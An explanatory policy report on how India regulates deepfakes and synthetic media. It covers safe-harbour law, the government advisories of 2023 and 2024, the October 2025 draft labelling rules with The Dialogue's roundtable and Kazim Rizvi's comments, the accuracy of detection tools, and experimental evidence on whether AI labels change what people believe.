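# Kazim Rizvi and The Dialogue on regulating deepfakes and synthetic media in India

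## Who Kazim Rizvi and The Dialogue are, and the Indian law they comment on

Kazim Rizvi is a lawyer and the founding director of The Dialogue, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi. The subjects it follows include the regulation of deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that use AI to make a real person seem to say or do something they did not. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, a broader term for anything AI has generated or altered, much of which is harmless.

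India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has dealt with deepfakes mainly through rules for online platforms. It sent platforms advisories in 2023 and 2024, published draft labelling rules in October 2025 and adopted final ones in February 2026. Most of the argument over these measures depends on older law that determines when a platform is legally responsible for what its users post.

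### Rizvi and his organisation

Before working on technology policy, Rizvi worked in the office of the politician Jay Panda and then led energy policy communications at the British High Commission in New Delhi, according to *Kazim Rizvi*, a short profile by People Matters. Berlin Science Week describes him as a widely published columnist on technology, public policy and politics, and a frequent commentator on television. People usually supply such biographies themselves, so they are better evidence of jobs held than of influence. *Kazim Rizvi*, a page on the site of the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists a September 2025 discussion about bringing the Global South into an American AI alliance.

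The Dialogue publishes research, comments on draft rules and convenes meetings where companies, lawyers and creators debate them. Its column with the legal publisher SCC Online, *The Dialogue*, covers intermediary liability and online safety, as well as encryption, financial technology and online gaming. Staff do much of this work. One of them, Kamesh Shekar, describes himself in Internet Society's *Kamesh Shekar* as a senior research associate who covers platform liability, AI governance and misinformation.

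The Dialogue's positions are not necessarily Rizvi's own. The organisation has produced a report on deepfakes, and in December 2025 it convened a roundtable on the draft labelling rules. *Stakeholders flag concerns over blanket labelling in draft IT rules*, an agency report of that roundtable in The Tribune, quotes only guests. No article or interview has surfaced in which Rizvi himself discusses deepfakes, though he often writes columns and may well have written one on the subject.

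Rizvi did comment on the underlying law as a guest on Newslaundry's *Digital Policy series* (2019), which the news site made with The Dialogue. He was there to discuss a government proposal to tighten platforms' duties. Speaking about hate speech, he argued that platforms should "not become arbitrators of free speech". Public speech can change governments, he said, and "you don't want that power to be with a few intermediaries." His argument can be used both against rules that make platforms judge their users' posts under threat of liability and against leaving platforms free to judge as they please. Newslaundry presented it as a call for accountability. Applying it to AI labels requires a further inference, because deciding whether software made a video is a different judgement from deciding whether the video is lawful.

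### Who pays for the work

Platforms have money at stake in these rules. A duty to label content adds engineering costs, and losing legal protection for users' posts could cost far more. Anyone reading a think tank's argument for lighter duties would want to know whether platforms fund the think tank. The profiles of The Dialogue on SCC Online and ITIF do not name a funder, and the report in The Tribune does not state who paid for the roundtable.

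This lack of disclosure doesn't show where the money comes from. According to ThePrint, Indian think tanks get money from consultancy projects, donations, and funding from government departments, philanthropists, corporations and international organisations. Some disclose their funders. When the head of the Centre for Internet and Society, another Indian research body, wrote about intermediary liability in Business Standard, the article carried a note that the centre receives grants from Facebook, Google and the Wikimedia Foundation.

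SOMO's *Big Tech Lobbying in India* gives a reason to want such notes. SOMO, a research group critical of corporate power, describes how technology companies fought an Indian competition bill in 2024. The companies lobbied directly and also financed consultancies, think tanks and events, whose output they could then cite in support of their case. One event in April 2024 had funding from companies including Meta and Google, which also took part. SOMO relies on an unnamed researcher for the claim that all this formed a "loop". Its account is evidence of how influence has worked in Indian technology policy, but it is not evidence about Rizvi's organisation, The Dialogue, which it does not mention.

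### How safe harbour works

An intermediary, in Indian law, is a service that hosts or transmits other people's content, such as a social network or a messaging app. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) protects intermediaries from liability for that content. Lawyers call the protection safe harbour, and it comes with conditions:

1. The intermediary keeps to a carrier's role. Broadly, it only gives access to what others post, or at least does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change what it contains.
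2. It exercises "due diligence" and follows the guidelines that the central government prescribes. This is section 79(2)(c), which Law and Other Things' *Intermediary liability and Safe Harbour* examines in detail.
3. It removes unlawful content quickly once it has "actual knowledge" of it or the government notifies it.

A platform that breaks a condition loses its legal protection, but whoever sues or prosecutes it must still show that it broke some other law.

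The due-diligence condition gives the government influence over intermediaries because MeitY defines diligence through the Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Rules of 2021 (the IT Rules). These rules replaced an earlier set from 2011 (Internet Society, 2021), and the ministry amended them in October 2022 and April 2023. The IT Rules put extra duties on significant social media intermediaries, meaning social media services with at least five million registered users in India.

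MeitY can change the IT Rules quickly because it does not need a new act of parliament. However, the rules may not go further than the act that authorises them, and a court can strike down any that do. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) raised a related concern about the 2025 draft, that MeitY had begun regulating AI through amendments to rules about intermediaries.

The Supreme Court defined "actual knowledge" in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). The case is best known for striking down section 66A of the IT Act, which had made offensive online messages a crime, but it also narrowed section 79. An intermediary has actual knowledge only when a court order or a government notification requires it to remove something, and the order must rest on a ground for which the constitution allows limits on speech, such as public order or defamation. Chandy and Mahesshwari (2025) explain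 in *Safe harbour under siege after AI content rules* that intermediaries would otherwise have to decide which complaints were legitimate, which is close to what Rizvi said in 2019.

On this reading an ordinary user's complaint does not by itself trigger the duty in section 79 to take content down. Yet the IT Rules attach duties to some complaints anyway, under the heading of due diligence. Rule 3(2)(b) gave platforms 24 hours to act when a person complained of content that showed them nude or in a sexual act, or that impersonated them, including through "artificially morphed images". After a court or government order, platforms had 36 hours. (The rules of February 2026 shortened both periods.)

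The complaint route is easiest to defend under *Shreya Singhal* for intimate images, because a platform can usually see what the complaint is about and needs little legal judgement to act on it. It is harder to defend for misinformation, because somebody has to decide what is true, which is close to the job the Court did not want platforms to have.

### What the older rules already covered

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) held that the existing rules covered deepfakes without amendment. It explained its reasoning in *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), a written answer to the lower house of parliament on 7 February 2024. Rule 3(1)(b) lists eleven types of content that users may not post. Item (v) covers misinformation and patently false information, and item (vi) covers content that impersonates another person. The ministry treated deepfakes as misinformation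 made with AI.

A video that clones a well-known banker's face and voice to sell a fraudulent investment is false and impersonates someone. The banker can complain to the platform, or a court or government agency can order removal, and the platform must then act within the time limit. If the platform's grievance officer refuses, the banker can appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, which the government set up for such disputes. A platform that fails in these duties loses safe harbour, according to the ministry, and may face prosecution under other laws, including section 469 of the Indian Penal Code, which covers forgery meant to harm a reputation.

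India's rules covered a fairly broad range of deepfakes. *Deepfake Defences*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes deepfakes that defraud, those that disinform, and those used for sexual abuse or extortion. In India, the rules on impersonation covered frauds, those on misinformation covered political fakes, and the 24-hour duty covered intimate images.

It is less clear how much the rules demanded of a platform before anyone complained. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY’s Advisory to Curb Deepfakes in India* describes the duty as making "reasonable efforts" to cause users not to post prohibited content, but the ministry told parliament that its policy was zero tolerance and "100% compliance". A platform that runs decent detection software but misses a tenth of the fakes has arguably met the wording of the rule, though it has plainly failed the ministry's standard.

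Accounts also differ on what happens after a breach. MeitY held that a platform that failed to comply would lose its protection "automatically". Probir Roy Chowdhury, a partner at the law firm JSA, is more cautious. In JSA's *AI deepfakes go mainstream, exposing limits of safeguards and regulations* (2026), he says that if a court concludes that a platform has not met its obligations, its immunity could weaken and victims could then pursue it. His account seems closer to how liability works in practice, since safe harbour is a defence that a platform raises when taken to court. The ministry's version may still change behaviour, because a platform that fears losing the defence has reason to remove doubtful posts without waiting for a court to rule.

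The misinformation item was also legally contested. In April 2023 MeitY amended it so that a government fact-check unit could identify false content about the government's own business. The Bombay High Court split over the amendment in January 2024, a verdict that *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* cites, and a third judge found against the government that September. The ruling left the rest of the item in place. Still, falsity alone is not a constitutional ground for restricting speech, and the government has a much stronger case against a deepfake that also defrauds or defames someone than against one that is merely untrue.

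These rules did not require anyone to disclose that a video was made with AI. In its answer to parliament, MeitY described deepfakes as media made or modified with AI "to dishonestly or fraudulently deceive", which excludes advertisements with synthetic voices and obvious parodies. A general labelling duty would cover both, which is where the later drafts departed from the older law.

### Labels, watermarks and metadata

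People often use "labelling" for several techniques that work differently. Strictly, a label is a notice that people can see or hear. A watermark is a signal inside the picture or sound itself, often imperceptible, that software can detect. Provenance metadata is information attached to the file that records how someone made and edited it. Suppose an AI-made video of a politician conceding an election initially has the words "AI-generated" in a corner of the frame, a watermark in the pixels and a metadata record naming the tool.

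If a viewer takes a screenshot of the video, the words in the picture survive unless the viewer crops them out. A notice that the platform displayed beneath the video survives only if the screenshot includes it. The metadata is lost because the phone writes a new file with its own data. A watermark carried in every frame may survive, but one in the soundtrack is lost. If the watermark was spread across many frames, a single still may not contain enough of it to detect.

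When someone else downloads the video and re-uploads it to another network, the words in the frame travel with it, but any notice from the first network stays with the original post. The new network will usually compress the video again and may discard the metadata, though a network that supports a provenance standard can read the record and show its own notice. A good watermark should survive ordinary compression, but it helps only if the new network runs the matching detector, and there is no universal one. The Dialogue made a similar point in its deepfake report, according to SME Futures' *Deepfakes in India*, calling standardised implementation across platforms crucial if watermarking was to be effective in India.

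Then the video reaches a family group on a messaging app. Unless the sender attaches it as a document, the app compresses it and typically strips the metadata. The watermark may survive, but if the app uses end-to-end encryption, its servers cannot check for it, so any check has to happen on someone's phone. The words in the corner are the only sign most people in the group will see, and anyone with basic editing software could have removed them along the way.

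These differences matter when writing a rule. In *India's AI Moment*, Jain (2026) proposes that AI media people could plausibly mistake for reality should carry an on-screen disclosure and a machine-detectable watermark "or provenance tag". The watermark and the tag are not equivalent, because a company that chose the tag could comply in full and still lose it when someone takes a screenshot.

More durable marks may reduce privacy. Iqubbal (2025), in *Building Trust in Synthetic Media Through Responsible AI Governance*, warns that watermarks and metadata can require access to personal data and so expose people who depend on anonymity, such as survivors of domestic violence. The risk depends on whether the mark is tied to an account or a device, which could identify someone, or signals only "made with AI". Iqubbal also notes that a woman who appears in a fake pornographic video still suffers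 shame and distress when the video carries a disclaimer, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing it is real. The duty to take the video down is the part of the law that helps her.

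## The 2023 and 2024 government advisories and The Dialogue's report on deepfakes

In early November 2023, a short video that appeared to show the Indian actor Rashmika Mandanna stepping into a lift spread across social media. Someone had put Mandanna's face on footage of another woman. Mandanna was "really hurt", according to Outlook Business' *Centre Sends Out Advisory To Social Media Intermediaries Over Deepfakes*. The fake was fairly crude, and Open's *Damned by Deepfakes* classes it as probably a "cheapfake", which people can make on a phone for little or no money.

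### The two advisories of 2023

On 7 November, the day after the video went viral, MeitY sent platforms an advisory reminding them of their existing duties. An advisory is a letter that tells platforms what the ministry expects of them without amending the rules. Outlook Business reported that MeitY had sent a similar one that February.

Under the advisory described in Indian Bureaucracy's *Centre issues advisory to social media intermediaries to identify misinformation & deepfakes*, large social networks were to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes, act on them within the time limits in the IT Rules, and remove such content within 36 hours of a report. Etemaad Daily noted that a platform that failed to do so could lose safe harbour.

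The advisory's 36-hour limit is odd because the IT Rules then set that limit for court and government orders. The rules gave platforms only 24 hours to act on a complaint like Mandanna's, so the advisory was looser than the law in her case. It was stricter for ordinary misinformation complaints, for which the rules allowed 72 hours. MeitY did tell platforms to act "well within" the limits in the rules, which presumably kept the 24-hour limit in force. But others repeated the 36-hour figure, including the law firm Fox Mandal in *MeitY Asks Social Media Intermediaries to Identify Deepfakes*.

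Identifying deepfakes was a larger demand on platforms than meeting the time limit. Staff can review a video after someone complains about it, but finding it before anyone complains requires software that can pick it out from everything else users upload.

MeitY also pointed to section 66D of the IT Act, which sets a prison term of up to three years for using a computer to cheat by impersonation. The section applies to whoever uses the deepfake, not to the platform, and it fits an investment scam better than a clip made for attention.

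The second advisory, dated 26 December 2023, went to all intermediaries and was mostly about what they tell their users. According to Vikaspedia, a government information portal, intermediaries had to explain the content that rule 3(1)(b) prohibits in "clear and precise language" when a user first registers and in regular reminders afterwards. According to an answer held by the Parliament of India, they also had to warn users at login. The login warning was probably meant to keep users from claiming that they did not know the rules, and platforms from claiming that they had not told them. It would probably not have stopped whoever made the Mandanna video.

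Two ministers had given different signals about new regulation. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced in November that the government would write regulations for deepfakes. By late December no draft had appeared and the government was promising amendments only "if and when required", according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023). His junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the existing rules already covered the problem comprehensively, as The Week (2023) reported. He had spent a month pressing this view on companies at the "Digital India Dialogues", which were run by the ministry, not Rizvi's think tank. In February 2024 he told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, much the same.

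JURIST also reports that the ministry did not share the full December advisory. Outsiders who wanted to comment, including The Dialogue, had to rely on the ministry's summary.

### The two advisories of March 2024

The advisory of 1 March 2024 went much further, telling intermediaries and platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or unreliable AI model. MeitY also told them to mark any content made with their software that might be used as misinformation or a deepfake, so that people could identify the intermediary or the first originator. They had 15 days to report to the ministry on what they had done.

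Deepfakes were only part of the reason for the advisory. Shortly before, a journalist had asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist", and the answer angered the government. Chandrasekhar called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and a breach of the law on intermediaries (Internet Governance Project, 2024). A general election was a few weeks away, and MeitY also warned platforms against letting their systems threaten the electoral process.

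A chatbot's answer about a politician is a different problem from a face swap. Google's own model wrote the Gemini answer, so Google may never have had the safe harbour that protects platforms for content their users post. The threat to withdraw that protection, though strong against a social network, is arguably weak against the maker of a chatbot.

Less than a year earlier, in April 2023, the government had told parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) writes that the advisory "jolted the industry". Chandrasekhar then posted on X that it applied only to large platforms and not to startups. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that this made things less clear, since nothing in the official text exempted startups and a minister's personal post may have no legal force. Nobody had defined "untested" either,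 so a small company with a new model could not tell whether it needed permission.

Two weeks later, on 15 March, MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped both the permission requirement and the status report, "presumably due to industry concerns", according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). Companies could now release an unreliable model if they labelled its output as possibly unreliable. But the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan reads the new version as expanding the due diligence expected of intermediaries to cover their use of AI tools, and IAPP notes that it exposed users as well as companies to prosecution.

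MeitY kept its request that synthetic media be marked. According to Saraf and Partners' summary, an intermediary whose service lets people create or alter such media was to ensure that the result was "labeled or embedded with permanent unique metadata or identifier". The "or" meant that a company could comply by embedding metadata, without showing viewers anything. Ordinary metadata is hardly "permanent", though. A watermark comes closer, but MeitY did not name a standard for one or say who would run the detectors.

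### Whether the advisories were binding

According to the IAPP, advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. Vaishnaw seemed to agree about the March text, which he described as guidance for testing AI products and not a regulatory framework. But according to an analysis on Mondaq, the ministry left companies unsure by tying its requests to due diligence, safe harbour and prosecution. It had also demanded immediate compliance.

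The duty in these letters to act on impersonation complaints was binding because the IT Rules already contained it. The permission requirement, the marking of AI content and the 36-hour limit for every report were new and had no basis in the existing rules. MeitY's best argument for them would have been the due-diligence condition in section 79. But the act lists the guidelines under that condition among the matters the government settles by making rules, which it has to lay before parliament, and a letter to companies does not go through that process. A platform that ignored the labelling request would probably have kept its defence in court, though few large companies with business in India would want to test this.

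No comment by Rizvi or The Dialogue on any of the four advisories has been found. This is a little surprising, since The Dialogue follows intermediary liability closely, but it does not imply approval.

### The government's fact-check unit

While MeitY was writing to platforms about deepfakes, it was also in court defending a more direct method against misinformation, the fact-check unit provided for in its April 2023 amendment. A social network or even an internet provider that did not remove what the unit flagged could lose safe harbour (MediaNama, 2023). The unit was meant only for content about the government, so it would have covered a faked video of a minister announcing a new tax but not the Mandanna video.

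In April 2023 the government's lawyer promised the Bombay High Court that the government would not set up the fact-checking unit before 5 July, according to an order of the Supreme Court of India (2024), and the High Court noted that the rule could not operate without a unit. The government notified the unit on 20 March 2024, five days after the last AI advisory. The Supreme Court suspended it the next day, according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns* (2024).

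The High Court had split that January, with Justice Gautam Patel finding the amendment unconstitutional and Justice Neela Gokhale upholding it. Justice A.S. Chandurkar broke the tie by siding with Patel, NewsX reported. Khaitan & Co's *Fact-Checking or Censorship?* (2024) dates the decision to 20 September. JSA's *Bombay High Court decision on fact-checking rule and its implications* (2024) gives 26 September, probably because the two-judge bench formally applied Chandurkar's opinion that day. According to AZB & Partners' *Bombay High Court Holds IT Rules Which Empowered Central Government to Establish* (2024), the court found that the amendment violated the constitutional guarantees of equality, free speech and the freedom to practise a profession.

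According to some summaries, the court struck down all of rule 3(1)(b)(v), the misinformation item, but Khaitan & Co name only clauses of the 2023 amendment as struck down. Without rule 3(1)(b)(v), MeitY's case that it needed no new law on deepfakes would have been much weaker.

Rizvi's view of the unit is not on record either, and his 2019 remarks to Newslaundry do not settle it. He might have supported a government unit because it would have spared platforms the role of arbiter that he objected to. But anyone who values public speech for its power to change governments has reason to object to a government deciding which claims about itself are false. It seems more likely that he would have opposed the unit, but this is an inference.

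### The Dialogue's report

The Dialogue wrote about deepfakes at length in a report called *Deepfakes in India: Prevention, Detection, Reporting, and Compliance*. The public account of it, an article in the business magazine SME Futures, does not give the report's date, authors or method. One expert in the article asks for changes to the Indian Penal Code, which a new code replaced in July 2024. This suggests the article dates from about then or earlier, though many lawyers kept using the old name.

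The article describes harms ranging from fake declarations of war by world leaders to blackmail, child sexual abuse material, election interference and communal violence. The Dialogue argued that India is more exposed than most countries to some of these harms because many people have little experience of digital media, the country has a history of violence between religious communities, and its many languages make fakes harder for software to detect.

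Besides standardised watermarking, The Dialogue recommended teaching media literacy in schools and running public awareness campaigns in several languages. It also wanted the government, technology companies and civil society to coordinate their response. Media literacy helps where the harm comes from people believing the fake, as with a forged speech before an election. Like a disclaimer, it does much less for a woman in a fake sexual video or a child in abuse material.

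SME Futures reports that The Dialogue called for "legal frameworks" alongside technology and awareness, but does not specify which frameworks. The article's specific legal proposals come instead from Siddharth Chandrashekhar, an advocate, who wants new criminal offences, stiffer penalties and mandatory consent for making synthetic media. The article does not attribute to The Dialogue any position on the advisories or on when a platform should lose safe harbour.

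### How well detection tools work

SME Futures puts the accuracy of detection tools between 72% and 96% but does not name the tools or the test material. It is unclear whether the range comes from The Dialogue's report, because the article credits the report only with the caveat that follows, that the tools often struggle with Indian languages and dialects.

Even a detector at the top of that range would mostly flag genuine videos if deepfakes were rare. If users upload 10,000 videos and 100 are deepfakes, a detector that is 96% accurate on both fake and genuine videos will catch 96 deepfakes and wrongly flag 396 genuine videos. Only about one in five flagged videos would be a deepfake. At 72% accuracy, the detector would catch 72 deepfakes and wrongly flag 2,772 genuine videos, so about one in forty flagged videos would be a deepfake. A platform that removed every flagged video for fear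 of losing safe harbour would therefore remove mostly genuine ones.

The numbers look better when people have already picked out what seems suspicious. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian project that works with 12 media organisations, runs a tipline for such material. According to the World Economic Forum (2024), it sends a clip to forensic experts if at least three tools indicate AI manipulation. If only three tools were used, each 72% accurate and with independent errors, requiring all three to agree would wrongly flag about 2% of genuine clips but miss more than 60% of fakes. Adding more tools while still requiring three to agree would catch more fakes but also wrongly flag more genuine clips.

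In practice the tools' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Detection tools are often trained on English recordings, according to SME Futures, so several may fail together on a clip in Bhojpuri or Tamil, and their agreement then proves little. Shaikh (2025), in *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes*, wrote that detection tools were still inconsistent across languages at the end of 2025. Her example is a three-minute clip from June 2025 in which the actor Shah Rukh Khan seemed to promote a "passive income" app. Fact-checkers at Factly, in Hyderabad, ran it through several tools and found that the voices were fabricated. Her article supports The Dialogue's caveat about languages but gives no error rate for any language, and the 72% to 96% range remains unconfirmed for current fakes.

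The government was developing its own tools. In November 2024, MeitY told the Delhi High Court about FakeCheck, a desktop program that looks for deepfakes without an internet connection. By then, the ministry had given it to selected law enforcement agencies to test. A year earlier, it had asked social networks to identify deepfakes among everything their users post.

Detecting a watermark does not depend on the speaker's language, but a fraudster can avoid watermarks by choosing a generator that does not add them.

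## The October 2025 draft labelling rules and The Dialogue's roundtable

Nearly two years after Vaishnaw announced that the government would regulate deepfakes, MeitY proposed the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025*. The draft would have made marking synthetic media a condition of safe harbour; the advisories had only requested it. MeitY released the draft on 22 October 2025 and invited comments until 6 November, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. Vaishnaw explained the aim to ThePrint: "Users must know what they are seeing."

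### What the draft required

MeitY built the draft on a new legal term, synthetically generated information (SGI), which it defined as information "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition mentions neither AI nor deception. It excludes an obvious cartoon, because nobody would take it for real, but arguably covers a genuine holiday photograph that a phone has brightened, since an algorithm altered it and it looks authentic.

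The draft could also be read more narrowly. Its phrase "in a manner that" could mean that the alteration itself must make the information appear authentic, in which case brightening a photograph would not count. A court might well prefer this reading, but a platform would not want to risk losing safe harbour by relying on it.

The first set of duties applied to any intermediary whose service lets people create or alter SGI. The intermediary had to attach a prominent label or "permanent unique metadata" to every item and could not let users remove it. Under the March 2024 advisory, a company could embed metadata without showing viewers anything. MeitY's draft removed that option by requiring both labels and metadata to be visible or audible, which in effect made the metadata a label too.

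MeitY's draft also required the mark to cover at least 10% of the visual surface or, for audio, to come during the first 10% of the running time. On an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the smallest permitted mark would be a band 108 pixels high across the full width, or a square about 455 pixels on each side.

The draft's wording could mean that the notice must fill the first 10% of an audio recording, or only that it must come somewhere within that time. For a one-hour podcast, the first reading requires a six-minute notice, while the second allows a single sentence. Under either reading, a clip cut from the middle of the podcast carries no notice. For video, MeitY did not specify how long the band had to stay on screen. Dhruv Garg, of the research firm Indian Governance and Policy Project, called the 10% rule one of the first attempts anywhere to set a measurable standard of visibility, The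 Express Tribune reported.

The draft also required significant social media intermediaries to ask users, before publishing an upload, whether it was SGI, and to check the answer using "reasonable and appropriate technical measures". If the user or the check confirmed that it was SGI, the platform had to show a notice, for which MeitY set no minimum size. An explanation at the end of the clause raised the standard by making platforms responsible for ensuring that no SGI appeared without a declaration or label, which no detector can guarantee. MeitY had left the same gap between "reasonable efforts" and "100% compliance" in the older rules.

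A platform that knowingly permitted SGI in breach of the rules, or failed to act on it, would count as failing in its due diligence. Under another clause, platforms would not lose safe harbour for removing prohibited content, whether after a complaint or on their own initiative. WITNESS feared that platforms would respond by taking down any AI-assisted content that looked risky. It asked MeitY to limit the protection to removals made in good faith and to ensure that users received notice, reasons and an appeal.

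### What Rizvi said about the draft

Rizvi commented on the draft in Rediff's *AI Rules Put Social Media Under Scanner* (2025). These are his only remarks on synthetic media that have surfaced. He thought effective labelling would be hard because of the problem's scale: "A vast amount of digital content today has been synthetically altered". He also pointed out that platforms below the five-million-user threshold would have to label only content made with their own tools. If a user uploaded synthetic media from elsewhere, a smaller platform "will have no obligation to label it".

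He read the draft correctly, since only large platforms had to ask users for declarations and check them. It is less clear whether he approved of this limit. It protects small companies from the cost of screening uploads, which was the article's concern, but it also lets people post unlabelled deepfakes on smaller platforms without having to declare them, though those platforms would still have to act on complaints. His remark about scale is more clearly a criticism, and it fits the broad reading of SGI, under which most of what people post might need a label.

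Others in the article went further. Rohit Kumar, of the policy firm The Quantum Hub, expected routine labelling to make people stop noticing labels. A social media executive said that someone with no technical skill could remove a watermark or label within minutes. A ministry official replied that large technology companies had assured MeitY they had the tools. They may all be right, because adding a label is much easier than preventing its removal.

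### The roundtable

The Dialogue held its roundtable on 8 December 2025, a month after MeitY's deadline for comments. Creators, lawyers, brand representatives and platforms met behind closed doors, and The Tribune's account comes from the organisers' press release. Everyone quoted in it objects to the draft, and it doesn't mention anyone from the ministry or anyone representing people harmed by deepfakes. The account is good evidence of what these industries wanted, but not of how a more mixed group would have judged the draft.

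No written submission by The Dialogue on the draft has been found. The arguments below are those of the roundtable's participants, though The Dialogue's choice of subject and guests suggests some sympathy with their views.

Tuheena Raj, a content creator, distinguished AI-authored content from AI-enhanced content. She said that almost everything in her industry is now enhanced, and that "my credibility is at stake" if captions or a clean-up tool put an AI banner on every video she made. She wanted strong labels mainly for finance, health, political messaging and deepfakes.

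Raj's proposal is a rough form of risk-tiered regulation, in which duties grow with the harm a use can do. It applies two tests, whether AI created the content or only enhanced it and whether the subject is high-risk, which can give conflicting results. A financial adviser who runs her own recording through a noise filter has only enhanced it, but her subject is finance. A bedtime story written by a model and read aloud by a synthetic voice is AI-authored but harmless. A workable rule would have to settle which test prevails, and the published account does not cover this.

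Akshat Agarwal, of the law firm AASA Chambers, blamed the lack of risk grading for "overbroad mandates that treat all content with suspicion". Advertisers warned of "liability dumping", in which compliance work falls to small creators and agencies. They also said they use AI for localisation, which is a harder case than captions. If an agency clones an actor's voice to dub an advertisement into Tamil, the result is a translation that also makes a real person seem to say words he never said. Anyone drafting an exemption for routine uses would have to decide whether the actor's consent is enough.

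Shivani Singh, of the content company Glance, doubted that blanket labelling would solve the deepfake problem and said that even "mature" jurisdictions did not have such detailed rules. The European Union's AI Act supports her argument, since according to WITNESS it requires disclosure when content is likely to mislead people about its authenticity, sets no percentage and makes allowance for art and satire. China fits her argument less well. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) mentions Chinese rules on how both AI providers and platforms must label such content.

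Participants also wanted shared provenance standards instead of "heavy detection obligations". Under a standard such as C2PA, which several large platforms have adopted, a platform reads a signed record in the file of how it was made, while a detector has to infer this from the picture or sound. Reading the record produces far fewer false positives, but it works only if the user's tool writes one and the user leaves it in place.

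### Two videos under the draft

Suppose two people upload videos to a large social network. One is a cook who filmed herself making dal and used an app to add captions and remove kitchen noise. The other is a fraudster who cloned the finance minister's face and voice to advertise an investment scheme. Hindustan Times' *Where AI labelling norms are ineffective* (2025) describes actual frauds that use deepfakes of the finance minister.

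On the broad reading of SGI, the cook's video counts. If the app's maker is an intermediary, it has to put a label over a tenth of the picture. The cook then has to declare the video synthetic when she uploads it, and the network adds its own notice. Viewers learn nothing useful about the dal from these labels, and some may think the cook is not a real person.

The fraudster uses a generator that adds no mark and declares that his video is genuine. Only the network's automated check could then detect the fake, and it may well miss it. If the check does detect it, the draft requires a label, which is a poor remedy for a scam. The older rule against impersonation already requires the network to act against such a video once the minister complains. A smaller network would not have to check his upload at all.

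The participants' proposals would help the cook a great deal but do much less about the fraudster. Exemptions for captions and clean-up tools would free her from the rules, with little downside for anyone. The fraudster's video would belong in the highest risk tier, but he would ignore that tier's duties as he ignores the others. His file would lack a provenance record, but most legitimate files lack one too, so a missing record proves little.

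Participants wanted to lighten the duty to check uploads, and their reason is sound, because detectors are unreliable. But that duty is the only part of the draft that could stop a fraudster before someone complains. Without it, the law has to depend on complaints, removal deadlines and the police after the video is already public. Relying on these is a defensible way to deal with fraud, but arguing for it is different from arguing that risk tiers would aim the rules better at deepfakes.

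### Whether labels change what people believe

MeitY's public defence of labelling was fairly modest. In January 2026 the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that a label "offers people the opportunity to examine it", according to LexisNexis' *AI labelling rules nearing finalisation, says IT Secretary S. Krishnan*. He added that the duties would fall on large companies with the know-how to meet them. Krishnan's claim requires only that viewers notice and understand the label, but labels must also change what viewers believe or do if they are to reduce the harm from deepfakes.

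Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling AI-generated media online* that several kinds of label lower belief in misleading AI-made images, the only kind they tested. Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore added honest posts, showing 1,354 people news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images. Labels also made people more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones.

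Both side effects probably occur because people treat a label, which tells them how an image was made, as a verdict on whether the claim is true. The cook would lose credibility for no good reason, which supports Raj's complaint. Someone who passes off a genuine photograph of an old riot as today's would gain credibility, because the photograph rightly carries no AI label. The fraudster would also gain credibility whenever the network's check missed him.

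With written arguments, labels seem to affect trust more than persuasion. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a representative sample of British adults, in which an AI label made text seem less accurate but had little wider effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. An argument for paying student athletes, for example, is no weaker because an AI wrote it. These findings may not apply to a deepfake of a minister, which relies entirely on the minister's authority to persuade.

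Confession videos are closer to that case. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a video in which a fictional local official appears to admit taking a bribe. In their second experiment, people saw either a real version with an actor or a deepfake, after getting no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. The table shows the share of each group who judged the official guilty because of the video.

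| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General reminder | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% in a control group that saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out, so the specific warning removed roughly half of the deepfake's influence. Some of the warned viewers presumably doubted the warning, but that does not explain all of the remaining influence. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to find the official guilty.

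The percentages are rough, as each group had only 34 to 48 people. Clark and Lewandowsky also concede that viewers may have treated the confession as part of a story and judged the speaker guilty, as they would a film villain. On the other hand, their warning was blunter than anything in MeitY's draft. A "synthetically generated" notice could refer to captions or to fraud, and if most videos carry one, viewers have little reason to suspect fraud. The last column also shows a risk of automated checks, because people were noticeably less likely to believe a real confession when it was wrongly called a deepfake. Such an error would help a politician who had been filmed taking a bribe.

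In follow-up experiments reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a warning again only partly reduced a deepfake's effect. Guilt scores were higher when the deepfake witness had an Indian accent than when the witness had a British one, perhaps because people detect fakes better in an accent they know. Most Indian viewers would be more familiar with an Indian accent, and none of these experiments tested labels on an Indian audience.

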